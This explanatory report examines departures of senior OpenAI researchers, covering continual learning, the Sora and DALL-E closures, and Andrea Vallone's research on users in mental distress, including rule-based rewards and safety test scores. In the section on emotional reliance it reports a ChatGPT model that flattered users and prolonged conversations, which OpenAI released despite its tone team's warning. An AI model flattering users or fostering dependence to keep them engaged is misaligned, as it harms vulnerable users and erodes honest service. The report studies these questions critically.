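But forgetting less is only part of continual learning. In the experiments, researchers chose the tasks and supplied a score for every answer, which most chatbot users don't do. Small losses also accumulate. If a model lost 1% of its remaining older skill with each new task, it would keep only about 37% after 100 tasks (0.99¹⁰⁰), compared with about 90% if it lost 0.1% per task. A system that learned from its work every day might go through 100 tasks in a few months, so it would need a loss rate close to 0.1%.

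A result from November 2026 comes closer to what Tworek wants. Jiajun Fan and colleagues gave an open 27-billion-parameter model access to its own weights and its graded answers to maths problems, and let it diagnose its failures. Faisal (2026) explains in *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights* that the model found an internal pattern separating the answers it finished from those on which it ran out of space, then edited its weights to weaken that pattern. Its accuracy on 490 unseen problems rose by 6.6 percentage points, or about 32 more correct answers. The researchers had set the test in advance, and a second, independent editing session also produced a significant gain.

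According to Downes (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, the team also gave models deliberately damaged weights to repair, and larger models repaired them better. Downes thought the paper might one day be seen as a turning point.

Both sides could cite this experiment as support. The model changed its own weights in response to failure, which Tworek said models could not do. But it was an existing language model, and this ability seems to improve with model size, as Pachocki would hope. The main reported gain came from fixing a bad habit that kept the model from using ability it already had, which is much easier than learning an unfamiliar trade from experience.

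None of these experiments compares a new architecture with a language model of similar size, so they can't show that Pachocki was right to reject Tworek's approach. But they weaken one argument for that approach, that today's models forget too badly for further training to be worth much. A direct test would give the same months of work experience to a model that learns in context, one that updates its weights, and one with a new design, then compare them on unfamiliar work. Testing the new design this way would probably require the kind of large experiment that Tworek couldn't get support for.

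### Core Automation

Tworek founded Core Automation within weeks of leaving. The company is developing learning algorithms that go beyond pre-training and reinforcement learning, and architectures meant to scale better than the Transformer, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation*. He wants models that learn continuously from experience and need 100 times less data.

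The company also aims to be "the most automated AI lab in the world", starting by automating its own research. This is close to OpenAI's goal of an automated researcher, but Tworek wants to use AI agents immediately to look for something better than current models.

The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns* noted early reports that Tworek was seeking between $500 million and $1 billion. The company raised $100 million in its first round at a valuation of $1 billion, reportedly with money from Nvidia and the investment firms Spark Capital and Accel, according to Sacra's *Core Automation*. By May it was discussing another $300 million to $500 million at a valuation of about $4 billion. In August it was looking to raise up to $500 million, according to a regulatory filing reported by Axios (2026), and had hired researchers from Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

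The first $100 million equals about two days of OpenAI's research and development spending in 2025, and $500 million would have been less than 3% of the year's total. OpenAI could therefore have afforded a serious test of Tworek's ideas, which supports the critics' case, although Pachocki worried that many such projects together would take too many resources from the main programme.

Other founders have made similar bets. Adaption Labs raised $50 million, and its co-founder Sara Hooker told Fortune (2026) that the returns from ever larger training runs were diminishing. Flapping Airplanes, a start-up, raised $180 million to look for methods that need far less data. Tworek's view thus had some support among founders, but investors who back a new laboratory are betting on a small chance of a huge return, and most would invest even if they thought Pachocki was probably right.

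Core Automation does not appear to have published any research results as of early December 2026, which is unsurprising for a company less than a year old. The dispute is therefore no closer to being resolved than it was in January.

### The forecast for 2029

Tworek told Core Memory that AGI would probably arrive by 2029. He thinks AGI requires continual learning, which he left OpenAI to work on, and the ability to perceive images and sound as well as text. He is therefore also predicting that somebody will solve continual learning within about three years of his departure.

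Tworek's prediction is bold, given that he thinks the best-funded laboratories have neglected the problem. It is more plausible if several approaches could work, including the one he doubts. If Pachocki's models learn well enough from context, very capable AI could arrive on Tworek's schedule, but his main reason for leaving OpenAI would have been wrong.

Tworek and Pachocki might not agree on whether AGI had arrived. Tworek concedes that models which solve olympiad problems and prove new theorems would count as AGI under some definitions, but he rejects those definitions because the models get stuck. If a system with fixed weights and a very long memory did most human work in 2029, Pachocki could cite it as AGI, while Tworek might still call it a tool.

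### Did ChatGPT decide the matter?

There is a case for blaming ChatGPT for Tworek's departure. According to The Decoder, he left because he wanted to do risky fundamental research, which he could no longer do at a company that put measures such as user growth first. He also thinks that competition makes all the large AI companies cautious. ChatGPT's users took up a large share of the chips that OpenAI added in 2025. With more chips to spare, OpenAI's leaders might have funded Tworek's project despite Pachocki's doubts.

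The evidence about the dispute itself suggests that it was about research rather than the priority given to ChatGPT. Tworek's opponent was Pachocki, the chief scientist, and the objection sources attributed to him was scientific. OpenAI's total research and development compute at least doubled in 2025, so the company had more to divide among its researchers and still chose not to give Tworek what he wanted. Pachocki also considers continual learning central to OpenAI's work. He seems to have rejected Tworek's way of pursuing it, and he might have done the same at a laboratory with no chatbot.

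Tworek's case therefore strongly supports one of the critics' claims, because even a vice-president with two major successes couldn't get the resources to pursue an alternative to OpenAI's main approach. It supports the Financial Times's headline claim, that the push on ChatGPT drove senior staff out, much less. Commercial pressure may have made OpenAI less willing to take a second large risk, but one research bet losing to another explains the known facts better. That would change if records of the decision showed that Pachocki had accepted Tworek's scientific case and OpenAI had refused him the chips because ChatGPT needed them.

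## What happened to the Sora and DALL-E teams

Sora made videos from written descriptions, and DALL-E made still images. The Financial Times's sources said the teams behind them also felt neglected and short of resources because OpenAI considered their projects less relevant to ChatGPT. Unlike Tworek, who wanted compute for an idea he hadn't yet been able to test at scale, these teams had already released their models to the public. OpenAI retired both models in 2026. It kept releasing better image generators for ChatGPT but stopped offering video generation.

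### Why video costs more than text

DALL-E 2, DALL-E 3 and Sora are diffusion models. To train one, a program adds random noise to a real picture and has the model estimate the noise. The program compares the estimate with the noise it added and adjusts the model's parameters. It repeats this with a huge number of pictures, at every level of noise from a faint grain to complete static. To make a new picture, the model starts from static, then repeatedly estimates the noise and removes a little of it, dozens of times. The user's description guides every estimate, so a picture that fits it gradually emerges.

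A video model has to process all the frames together, since a ball that rolls behind a chair should come out on the other side. The model cuts the video into small blocks, each covering a patch of the picture for a fraction of a second. The Sora team discussed these "spacetime tokens" in Sequoia Capital's interview *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*. The invented but realistic numbers below show how the amount of computation grows.

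| Output | Pieces | Times the model processes each piece | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text answer of 500 tokens | 500 | 1 | 500 |
| One image | 1,000 | 50 | 50,000 |
| Ten-second video | 60,000 | 50 | 3,000,000 |

The video takes 60 times as much processing as the image and 6,000 times as much as the text. The true gap in cost between video and text is probably smaller, because the largest language models do more work per piece than a video model does, and chips run more efficiently when they process thousands of pieces at once than when they produce tokens one after another. But the table also leaves out a factor that would widen the gap. A Transformer does more work per piece as the number of pieces grows, and a video has far more of them.

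### "A startup within a startup"

*The Sudden Fall of OpenAI’s Most Hyped Product Since ChatGPT* (Jin and Toonkel, 2026), a Wall Street Journal article, gives the fullest account of Sora inside OpenAI. Bill Peebles and Tim Brooks, who became friends as doctoral students at Berkeley, joined OpenAI in early 2023 to build models that could simulate the physical world. They showed Sora to the public in February 2024, and OpenAI released it that December. Their group belonged to a world simulation team under Aditya Ramesh, the first author of the original DALL-E paper. It worked separately from the core research team building the language models, and was so secretive that some former employees called it a startup within a startup.

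Jin and Toonkel report that some OpenAI researchers were surprised by how much compute the Sora team got, which is hard to reconcile with neglect. Researchers can see on an internal dashboard how the company divides its chips between groups. Video tools made little money and did nothing to improve the language models. When Meta tried to hire Peebles in the spring of 2025, OpenAI gave him a raise, and soon afterwards he was overseeing both a new video model and a consumer app.

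Both groups of anonymous sources had an interest in the question. People who worked on language models competed with the Sora team for chips and might have thought any large allocation to video was excessive. People on the Sora team knew what their next model would need and could have thought the same number on the dashboard was too low.

### The app and its costs

OpenAI released the Sora 2 model and the Sora app on 30 September 2025. Its announcement, *Sora 2 is here* (2025), compared the original Sora to GPT-1, OpenAI's first and very limited GPT language model, and said that systems able to simulate the world would be "critical for training AI models that deeply understand the physical world". App users typed in a scene and, after a few minutes, got a ten-second video, often starring themselves or Altman, who had volunteered his likeness.

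The Sora app passed a million downloads within about ten days, faster than ChatGPT had, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Discontinuing Sora AI Video App* (2026). Interest faded after OpenAI, facing complaints about fake videos of celebrities, stopped users from showing famous people without their consent. According to the web analytics firm Similarweb, the number of users peaked at roughly a million and then fell below 500,000.

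Estimates of the app's cost differ widely. A person familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that Sora was losing about $1 million a day. PetaPixel's *The Sora Embarrassment is a Reflection of OpenAI’s Juvenile Culture* (2026), an opinion piece, puts the running cost at $15 million a day and total revenue at $1.4 million. With so little revenue, the daily loss would have been nearly the same as the running cost, so the two figures can't both be right. The higher one is hard to believe because it implies that the app cost about $1.4 billion in the last three months of 2025, nearly a fifth of the cost of revenue in OpenAI's audited accounts for the entire year.

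Even the lower figure, a loss of $1 million a day on 500,000 users, is bad for a consumer product, since it comes to about $60 per user per month. But over a year it would total $365 million, less than 1% of the compute spending that Brockman expected for 2026. The app's running losses alone therefore don't explain why executives thought Sora was using far too many chips. The executives must also have been counting the training of new video models, or the chips that video would need if it became popular.

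### The decision to close it

The code red of December 2025 had no documented effect on Sora. The app was not among the products that Altman reportedly postponed, and OpenAI signed its largest Sora deal that same month. Disney agreed to license more than 200 characters for Sora videos, become a major customer, and invest $1 billion in OpenAI.

Sora's use had stopped growing by the end of the year, and executives began to look at it more critically. The research team was about to train a new model that would generate videos inside ChatGPT. OpenAI worked out what the training would cost and cancelled it.

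Executives may also have worried about the cost of serving such a model. A successful video feature could have lost the company more money than the failing app did. If only 1% of ChatGPT's 800 million users had made videos as often as Sora's users did, at the same loss of $2 per user per day, OpenAI would have lost $16 million a day, or nearly $6 billion a year.

OpenAI announced the closure on 24 March 2026, the same month its leaders told staff to drop "side quests". It was weeks away from finishing a language model code-named Spud and wanted chips for the coding and business products that would run on it. Friar told CNBC, "We just are facing a lack of compute," and added that the decision was "not a 'never'" for creative tools, as quoted in The Decoder's *Disney pulls out of OpenAI partnership*. The company's farewell post first said goodbye to "Sora", but OpenAI later changed this to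 the "Sora app", which led to speculation that it would keep offering the model in some form. That speculation ended when an internal memo ruled out video in ChatGPT.

OpenAI's help page *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* confirms that the Sora app and website closed on 26 April 2026, less than seven months after the app's launch. The company set 24 September as the last day for the programming interface (API) through which other companies' software used the model.

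Many Disney executives learned of the decision less than an hour before the public did. OpenAI had been testing a business version of Sora that Disney expected to use from the spring for work ranging from marketing campaigns to special effects. Disney never made its $1 billion investment, and by the end of March it was talking to more than a dozen other companies about AI tools. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026), Disney was to receive stock warrants (rights to buy shares later) and no cash fee for the licence. OpenAI therefore gave up little immediate income from the licence, but it lost a prospective investor and a large customer.

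### Peebles and the case for distance

Peebles and Kevin Weil, who ran OpenAI's science initiatives, both announced on 17 April 2026 that they were leaving. In his farewell note, which Peters quoted in The Verge, Peebles thanked Altman, Chen, Ramesh and Pachocki for letting his team pursue ideas away from the company's "mainline roadmap". He wrote that it was tempting to "mode collapse to the most important thing". Mode collapse is a fault in which a generative model meant to produce many kinds of output keeps producing a few. Peebles argued that "cultivating entropy", meaning variety, "is the only way for a research lab" to thrive.

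In his farewell note, Peebles criticizes OpenAI's concentration on ChatGPT but credits the bosses who ordered it with protecting unusual research. Farewell notes are usually polite, but he could have thanked them without giving them that credit. His account is consistent with the dashboard story, in which Sora had more support than its usefulness to the language models would have justified.

Sora's history partly supports his argument. A team that had to show every month or two how its work helped the language models would have struggled to justify a video generator in 2023. But Sora was also easy to close because no language model depended on it. OpenAI could cancel Sora's next training run without delaying Spud or weakening Codex.

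His exit also doesn't fit well with the idea that researchers left because OpenAI wanted products instead of long-term research. By the time he left, the company had taken away his team's product and told the team to concentrate on research. His next venture suggests that he still wanted to make videos for customers. He started a company with the Hollywood executive Jeffrey Katzenberg to train video models for filmmakers, according to The Information's *Jeffrey Katzenberg Teams Up with Former OpenAI Sora Head*. The third founder is Sujay Jaswa, a former chief financial officer of Dropbox.

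In October 2026 OpenAI was negotiating to let this company adapt Sora and sell it as a professional film tool, in exchange for shares. The two sides hadn't settled whether the start-up would receive the model's weights, and neither had commented publicly, according to 智东西's *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting. Such a deal would let OpenAI share in any success without using its own chips. It would also suggest that OpenAI still saw some commercial value in Sora, though not enough to justify the compute.

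### How images moved into ChatGPT

By the time OpenAI retired DALL-E, it had already replaced it with something better. In March 2025 the company gave ChatGPT a new image generator built into GPT-4o, the chatbot's language model at the time. OpenAI described the generator as autoregressive, meaning it builds an image piece by piece, much as a language model builds a sentence. DALL-E 3 had been a separate diffusion model to which ChatGPT sent a description. The new generator could use GPT-4o's knowledge and what the user had said earlier in the conversation.

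| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | GPT-4o's image generator replaces DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT |
| 14 November 2025 | OpenAI tells developers that it will shut down DALL-E 2 and 3 |
| December 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT Image 1.5 |
| April 2026 | OpenAI releases GPT Image 2 |
| 12 May 2026 | DALL-E 2 and 3 close to developers |
| 30 August 2026 | OpenAI retires the last DALL-E tool in ChatGPT |
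| By 10 November 2026 | GPT Image 2.6 is available in two versions |

The first two dates come from ModelsLab, which sells competing image models and had an interest in making DALL-E's end sound abrupt. OpenAI's *Deprecation Reminder* confirms the May shutdown, and Tom's Guide's *You have until August 30 to save your ChatGPT DALL-E images* gives the August date. OpenAI's list of retirements for developers shows how quickly the successors followed one another. On 10 November 2026, the company announced that it would shut down GPT Image 2, then less than seven months old, in February 2027.

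OpenAI released four generations of image models in about 20 months. The full name of GPT Image 1.5 includes the date 16 December 2025, about two weeks after Altman asked for better images in the code red memo. The model was four times as fast as its predecessor, 20% cheaper, and better at putting legible text into pictures, according to *GPT Image 1.5 Replaces DALL-E as OpenAI's Default Image Generator* (2026). OpenAI must have begun work on it well before the memo, so Altman's request can't have been the reason it built the model.

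The newspaper's reference to the DALL-E team is puzzling, given how quickly new image models were arriving. By February 2026, ChatGPT's main image feature had not used DALL-E 3 for almost a year, and OpenAI had announced that it would shut the model down. If the sources meant people who still maintained the old models or wanted to build new diffusion models, a shortage of resources would be unsurprising. If they used the old name for everyone working on images, the complaint may still have been sincere, since a team can be overworked and short of chips while it ships new models. In that case, the complaint would be evidence of how the team felt, but only weak evidence that OpenAI didn't care about its work.

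Image generation was easier to absorb into ChatGPT than video. Images cost far less to generate, and a user may want one mid-conversation for a slide, a recipe or a birthday card. An image model built into the language model also benefits from research on the language model. People who thought a separate kind of model was the better scientific route lost out.

### Neglect, cost or weak demand

The word "neglected" fits the Sora team's last months much better than its earlier history. Through the autumn of 2025, the team had a generous amount of compute, a flagship model and a launch that Altman compared to ChatGPT's. Executives became less patient around the turn of the year, and by March they had cancelled the team's next model. The Financial Times published its article during this change, and its sources may have accurately described the pressure on the team at the time.

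Their explanation for the squeeze is less convincing. Low relevance to ChatGPT can't be the whole reason that OpenAI cancelled a video model intended for ChatGPT. The company's spokeswoman said that it was directing compute to where it would produce "the most long-term economic value". In the spring of 2026 that meant software for programmers and businesses, where Anthropic was ahead, so Codex displaced Sora more directly than ChatGPT did.

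Weak demand is enough to explain why OpenAI closed the app, which had lost half its users and was losing $2 a day on each of those who remained. It explains less well why OpenAI gave up video altogether. Google and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, continued to develop video models, as The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* pointed out, so competitors with plenty of chips saw a market. Google also designs its own AI chips, which makes processing cheaper, and owns YouTube, an obvious place to use the results.

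Weak demand and neglect are also hard to separate because each can cause the other. Industry sources told The Verge, in an article quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, that Sora lagged behind competing video models. A model that falls behind loses users, which gives executives a reason to give it less compute. But the dashboard story makes underfunding an unlikely cause of Sora's early decline, and the app lost much of its appeal because OpenAI restricted celebrity likenesses, which it could hardly have avoided.

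The other possible uses of video's chips therefore seem to have mattered most. Quarterly figures for how many chips OpenAI allocated to video, language-model research and Codex from mid-2025 to March 2026 would test this. If video's allocation fell before users began to leave the app, the Sora team's complaint would be stronger than it looks now.

### World simulation and the robots

OpenAI said it was ending the product and keeping the research. A spokesperson told Engadget that the Sora researchers would work on "world simulation research to advance robotics" (*OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app*, 2026). The idea was that a model able to predict how a scene will look after a cup tips over has learned something about cups, gravity and liquids, which a robot could use to plan its movements. The team's goal, according to the memo that ruled out video in ChatGPT, was "automating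 the physical economy".

Nominally, this moved the researchers from a consumer product to exploratory research, the opposite of the shift the Financial Times described. It also gave them a new application to justify their work, but that justification weakened within eight months.

OpenAI disbanded its separate robotics team in November 2026, according to Shao's Fortune report, *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (2026). Robotics researchers joined the main research organisation under Chen, while the applied and hardware staff moved to Brockman's organisation. A spokesperson said that OpenAI's researchers had assumed at the start of the year that building on models such as Sora was the best way to make progress in robotics, but that general-purpose models such as GPT-6 Astra had since proved able to control robots directly. OpenAI said it remained committed to robotics, and Altman was aiming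 to show a humanoid robot in public in 2027.

Some evidence supported the change of method. In an Nvidia study that Shao cited, an agent running GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 74.8% of attempts on a simulated test of handling objects, compared with 51.0% for specialised robotics models on the same leaderboard. O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI bets general models can replace robot brains*, objected that results in simulation often don't hold up in real deployments, and that a robot on a factory floor can't wait for instructions from a distant data centre. These problems are serious for a robot that needs to react in a fraction of a second, but less so for one that uses the large model only to plan.

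The Nvidia result supports Pachocki's preference for scaling general methods over building a different model for each problem. It doesn't show that OpenAI's world-simulation research would have failed, because the comparison was with specialised robotics models, not a robot controller built on a successor to Sora. It is unclear how many former Sora researchers still work on such a successor. They now have to justify it to a research organisation whose language models can already do part of the job.

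## Andrea Vallone and research on users in mental distress

Andrea Vallone's research focused on ChatGPT, so a company prioritizing ChatGPT had good reason to support it. The Financial Times nonetheless attributed both her departure and Jerry Tworek's to the move away from long-term research, and TechBriefly (2026) also grouped the two in its summary.

In her last year at OpenAI, Andrea Vallone, who founded the model policy team, led research on how a model should respond when a user seems too dependent on it or shows early signs of mental distress. She wrote on LinkedIn that this question had "almost no established precedents" (quoted in Field, *An OpenAI safety research lead departed for Anthropic*, The Verge).

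### Turning a written policy into training

Vallone also helped develop rule-based rewards, a way of training a model to follow a detailed safety policy. Developers usually ask people to rate a model's answers, then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings. If the instructions are vague, the raters rely on their own preferences. In one OpenAI experiment on self-harm, some raters favoured answers that gave a US suicide hotline number, which wouldn't have helped users elsewhere. Correcting such a bias can mean collecting the ratings again.

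Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, a paper Vallone co-wrote, replaced most of the human safety ratings with the following procedure:

1. Staff write a policy that sorts requests into types and assigns each type a response. The model should answer harmless requests, refuse dangerous ones briefly, and give a "soft refusal" to someone who asks about methods of self-harm, acknowledging the person's feelings but withholding the methods.
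2. They break the policy into short statements that are either true or false of a reply, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user".
3. They write rules that rank combinations of these statements as ideal, less good or unacceptable.
4. A language model, the grader, reads each reply and estimates the probability that each statement is true.
5. A formula multiplies each probability by a weight and adds the results to the reward model's score for helpfulness. A program chooses the weights so that better replies outscore worse ones by a clear margin.
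6. Reinforcement learning adjusts the chatbot towards replies with higher totals.

In this invented example, a user has asked for methods of self-harm. The middle columns give the grader's probabilities.

| Reply | Helpfulness score | Acknowledges feelings (weight +1) | Criticises the user (weight −1.5) | Gives methods (weight −4) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind refusal | 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.9 |
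| Scolding refusal | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.01 | −0.3 |
| Full answer | 2.0 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.98 | −1.7 |

Helpfulness alone would have rewarded the most dangerous reply.

The researchers compared three versions of a large model. Team members judged the replies without knowing which version had written them. The version trained only to be helpful avoided unsafe content 93.6% of the time and answered 98.1% of harmless requests. The version trained with human safety ratings avoided unsafe content 100% of the time but refused about 15% of harmless requests. The version trained with rule-based rewards scored about 97% on both measures. The researchers labelled only 518 replies by hand, to tune the grader's instructions.

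The researchers had more trouble with soft refusals, which the model wrote in a poor style until they added more requests of this kind to its training. OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* dates the company's use of the method to the launch of GPT-4 and acknowledges that it is harder to apply to subjective tasks. The method also requires a finished policy. Mu and colleagues assume that the people responsible have already agreed on what a model should do, but Vallone was still working on that question for users in distress.

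### Why emotional reliance is hard to train away

Emotional reliance can build up over weeks of conversations in which every reply is kind and harmless, so a grader may not be able to detect it from a single reply, as they could a judgmental remark. OpenAI looks for signs that a person is exclusively attached to the model at the expense of their relationships, well-being or obligations, and tries to distinguish this from healthy use.

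The company first studied the problem with researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) combined an automated analysis of more than 3 million conversations, a survey of over 4,000 users, and a 28-day randomised trial of nearly 1,000 people. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional conversations. The effects of voice conversations on well-being depended on the person's initial emotional state and how long they used ChatGPT.

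The people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries's New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. This doesn't prove that heavy use harmed them. The researchers randomly assigned settings such as voice or text, but participants could choose how long to talk, and lonely or unhappy people may have talked longer.

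Either explanation is awkward for a company that wants people to use its product more. The safety researchers suggested prompting people to take a break from very long sessions, but weren't sure how hard to press the product team. Three employees told the newspaper that some colleagues thought the study was too small and poorly designed. OpenAI took up the idea of break prompts only months later, after reports of severe harm to some users.

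Warmth causes a similar conflict. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone warned that a model due in spring 2025 flattered users and prolonged conversations too much. OpenAI overruled the team after tests showed that people kept coming back, according to an extract from the investigation in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. In October, after OpenAI had made the chatbot safer, ChatGPT's head, Nick Turley, told staff that the new version wasn't connecting with users. He set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year, Gizmodo reported.

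Encouraging a lonely person to call a friend may be the best reply for that person, but it may also end the session. If OpenAI judges a new model partly by how often people return, such replies count against the model. A company could instead, for instance, ask users months later whether ChatGPT had helped them, but the answers would come too late for most release decisions.

### The October 2025 results

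OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025 and published the results on 27 October, the same month staff learned that Vallone was leaving. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors had contributed by writing ideal answers, rating responses or advising on the approach. OpenAI wrote detailed guides to good and bad behaviour in sensitive conversations and used them to train and test the model. These guides serve much the same purpose as the written policy in rule-based rewards, although OpenAI's account of the update doesn't mention that method.

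OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported three kinds of measurement. "Undesired" responses are those that fall short of the company's guides.

| Measurement | Psychosis, mania and delusions | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in undesired responses in recent real use, compared with the August model | −65% | −65% | −80% |
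| Change in undesired responses as judged by clinicians, compared with the older GPT-4o | −39% | −52% | −42% |
| Acceptable responses in automated tests, August to October | 27% to 92% | 77% to 91% | 50% to 97% |

The often-quoted 65–80% reduction comes from the top row. It is a relative figure, and OpenAI did not publish the underlying rates. A fall from 10% of sensitive conversations to 3.5% and a fall from 1% to 0.35% are both 65% reductions, but the first would leave ten times as many people with a bad answer.

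The clinicians' results depend least on OpenAI's own grading. Psychiatrists and psychologists compared more than 1,800 responses. They agreed with one another on whether a response was acceptable only 71–77% of the time, which suggests that part of the difficulty is deciding what the model should say. Their results can't confirm the 65–80% figure, because they compared the new model with GPT-4o and the conversations were unusually difficult.

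OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives more precise automated scores. Between the August and October models, the score rose from 0.507 to 0.976 for emotional reliance and from 0.273 to 0.926 for mental health, a category that covers delusions, psychosis and mania. A score of 0.273 means a grading model found no violation of OpenAI's policy in 27.3% of the responses. OpenAI did not have these two tests when it released the August model, and ran them on it afterwards.

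OpenAI built the tests around cases in which its existing models gave poor answers, and warned that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. The August model's 73% failure rate therefore doesn't mean that it failed 73% of distressed users. Selecting cases this way also makes improvement look larger. Suppose two models each fail in 5% of hard conversations, but in different ones. On a test made only of the first model's failures, the first model would score 0 and the second would get a perfect score, even though they are equally good. OpenAI didn't say how many of its cases came from the August model, so the size of this effect is unknown.

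The tests also changed quickly. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) gave the same August model 0.688 for emotional reliance instead of 0.507. The October model still scored far higher, so the improvement was probably real, though its size is uncertain. But the next default model, GPT-5.1 Instant, which OpenAI described as "more conversational", scored lower than the October model on both emotional reliance (0.945, down from 0.986) and mental health (0.883, down from 0.944). Early measurements in real use also suggested a decline on emotional reliance, though with low statistical confidence, and a slight improvement on mental health.

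### How many users are affected

OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% may be unusually attached to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the other two.

Gizmodo reached its total of roughly three million by adding the three groups together, but OpenAI notes in its footnotes that some users belong to more than one. The number of users could therefore be anywhere from 1.2 million to just under 3 million.

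Another footnote explains why even the separate estimates are uncertain. If 70 of 100,000 users show signs of psychosis or mania, a detector that finds 90% of them and wrongly flags just 0.1% of everyone else would flag 63 people correctly and about 100 by mistake. A stricter detector would wrongly flag fewer people but miss more of the 70.

### An "impossible" mission

The Financial Times reported an anonymous claim that Vallone's mission at OpenAI had been "impossible". The word could mean that nobody knew how to solve the problem, that OpenAI's growth targets kept undermining the solutions, or that her team had too few people or chips. Only the last reading would directly support the newspaper's thesis about resources.

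Vallone has not publicly given any of these as her reason. She described the research question in her post about leaving, and in the one about her new job she wrote that she was "eager to continue my research at Anthropic", where she would work on shaping the behaviour of its model Claude. People rarely criticise a former employer in such posts, so her silence doesn't show that she was content. But she chose to keep working on the problem, which suggests she didn't think it was hopeless.

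At Anthropic she joined the alignment team, which studies the main risks of AI models and how to address them. She reports to Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024 and publicly criticized its attention to safety. Sam Bowman, another leader of the team, wrote that he was proud of how seriously Anthropic took the question of how an AI system should behave. Anthropic also sells a chatbot, so she still faces commercial pressure. That pressure may differ from OpenAI's, since Anthropic is strongest with businesses and programmers, who don't usually want a companion.

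### Safeguards after her departure

OpenAI continued this work on 7 May 2026, when it began to offer Trusted Contact, an optional feature that lets adults nominate a friend or relative, who must accept. If an automated system detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained staff then review the case, aiming to do so in under an hour, and decide whether to send an alert. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), the alert contains no part of the user's conversations. The feature helps only people who set it up before a crisis and have someone to nominate, which may exclude some of the most isolated users.

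A week later OpenAI described an update that helps ChatGPT notice warning signs spread over a long conversation or several separate ones. After the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued over his suicide, the company had admitted that its safeguards became less reliable in long conversations. A separate model now writes short "safety summaries" of worrying earlier conversations, which ChatGPT uses for a limited time and only when there is a serious safety concern. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases improved by 50% in long single conversations and by 39% across several, but again omits the starting rates.

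OpenAI also replaced its fixed test conversations with simulated users who react to what the model writes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) explains that the grader now checks every reply instead of only the last. In August the newest default models scored well on mental health and emotional reliance but did worse on self-harm:

| Share of replies within policy | GPT-5.5 Instant (June version) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August version) |
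|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 0.991 | 0.981 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.989 | 0.961 |
| Self-harm | 0.967 | 0.901 |

The fall in the self-harm score was statistically significant. A score of 0.901 per reply can also mean a high failure rate per conversation. If failures were independent, a conversation with 20 replies would have a 12% chance of containing no failures (0.901²⁰), compared with 51% at the June score. Failures probably cluster in a few conversations, so the true gap is likely smaller. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reported no increase in bad responses during trials with real users, and the company released the model and promised to investigate the discrepancy.

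Outside evaluations have been mixed. By November 2025 the MIT group that had worked with OpenAI had found ChatGPT's new model much better in simulated mental health crises, but still weak when users said they felt addicted to chatbots. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, an October 2026 study, compared four companies' models in conversations with simulated users in crisis. When a simulated teenage girl disclosed suicidal thoughts, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 asked directly about her intentions in their first reply, while Gemini and Grok handled later parts of the conversation badly. The study nonetheless put GPT-5.5's rate of "high-intensity" harm at 10–23%, compared with 8–12% for Claude.

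The child-safety organisation Common Sense Media was harsher that same month, calling ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after it failed in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). In OpenAI's August tests for under-18s, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 0.987 on self-harm and 0.808 on eating disorders. Because such scores count only violations of OpenAI's own policy, a reply can pass and still be a poor answer to give a child. The blogger thezvi had already criticised this way of scoring in *GPT 5.5*.

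### Resources and goals

The available evidence mostly suggests that OpenAI did not cut resources for this work. The company hired a full-time psychiatrist in March 2025, recruited the clinicians, and made emotional reliance and mental health part of its standard tests for new models. Fortune (2025) reported in November that Fidji Simo, who ran the company's applications, had made mental health one of her first initiatives. Lawsuits and press coverage gave executives strong reasons to pay for this work, whatever they thought of long-term research. OpenAI has published no figures for Vallone's own team, so the team may still have been short of staff or compute.

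There is better evidence that Vallone's work conflicted with OpenAI's commercial goals than that it lacked resources. Executives overruled a warning about flattery because users liked the flattering model, and the head of ChatGPT wanted more daily users while Vallone's team was trying to reduce unhealthy use. This conflict could have made her job miserable even with a generous budget. It would also result from putting ChatGPT first, though it is not the result the Financial Times emphasised. Her case is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI took resources away from research. It can show that commercial goals drove her out only if she or a close colleague gives that reason on the record.

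## Tom Cunningham and the independence of OpenAI's economic research

Unlike Vallone, Tom Cunningham told his colleagues why he was leaving. He objected to limits on what OpenAI's economists could publish. Compute was not the issue, since the economists need little of it to study labour statistics, surveys and records of how people use ChatGPT.

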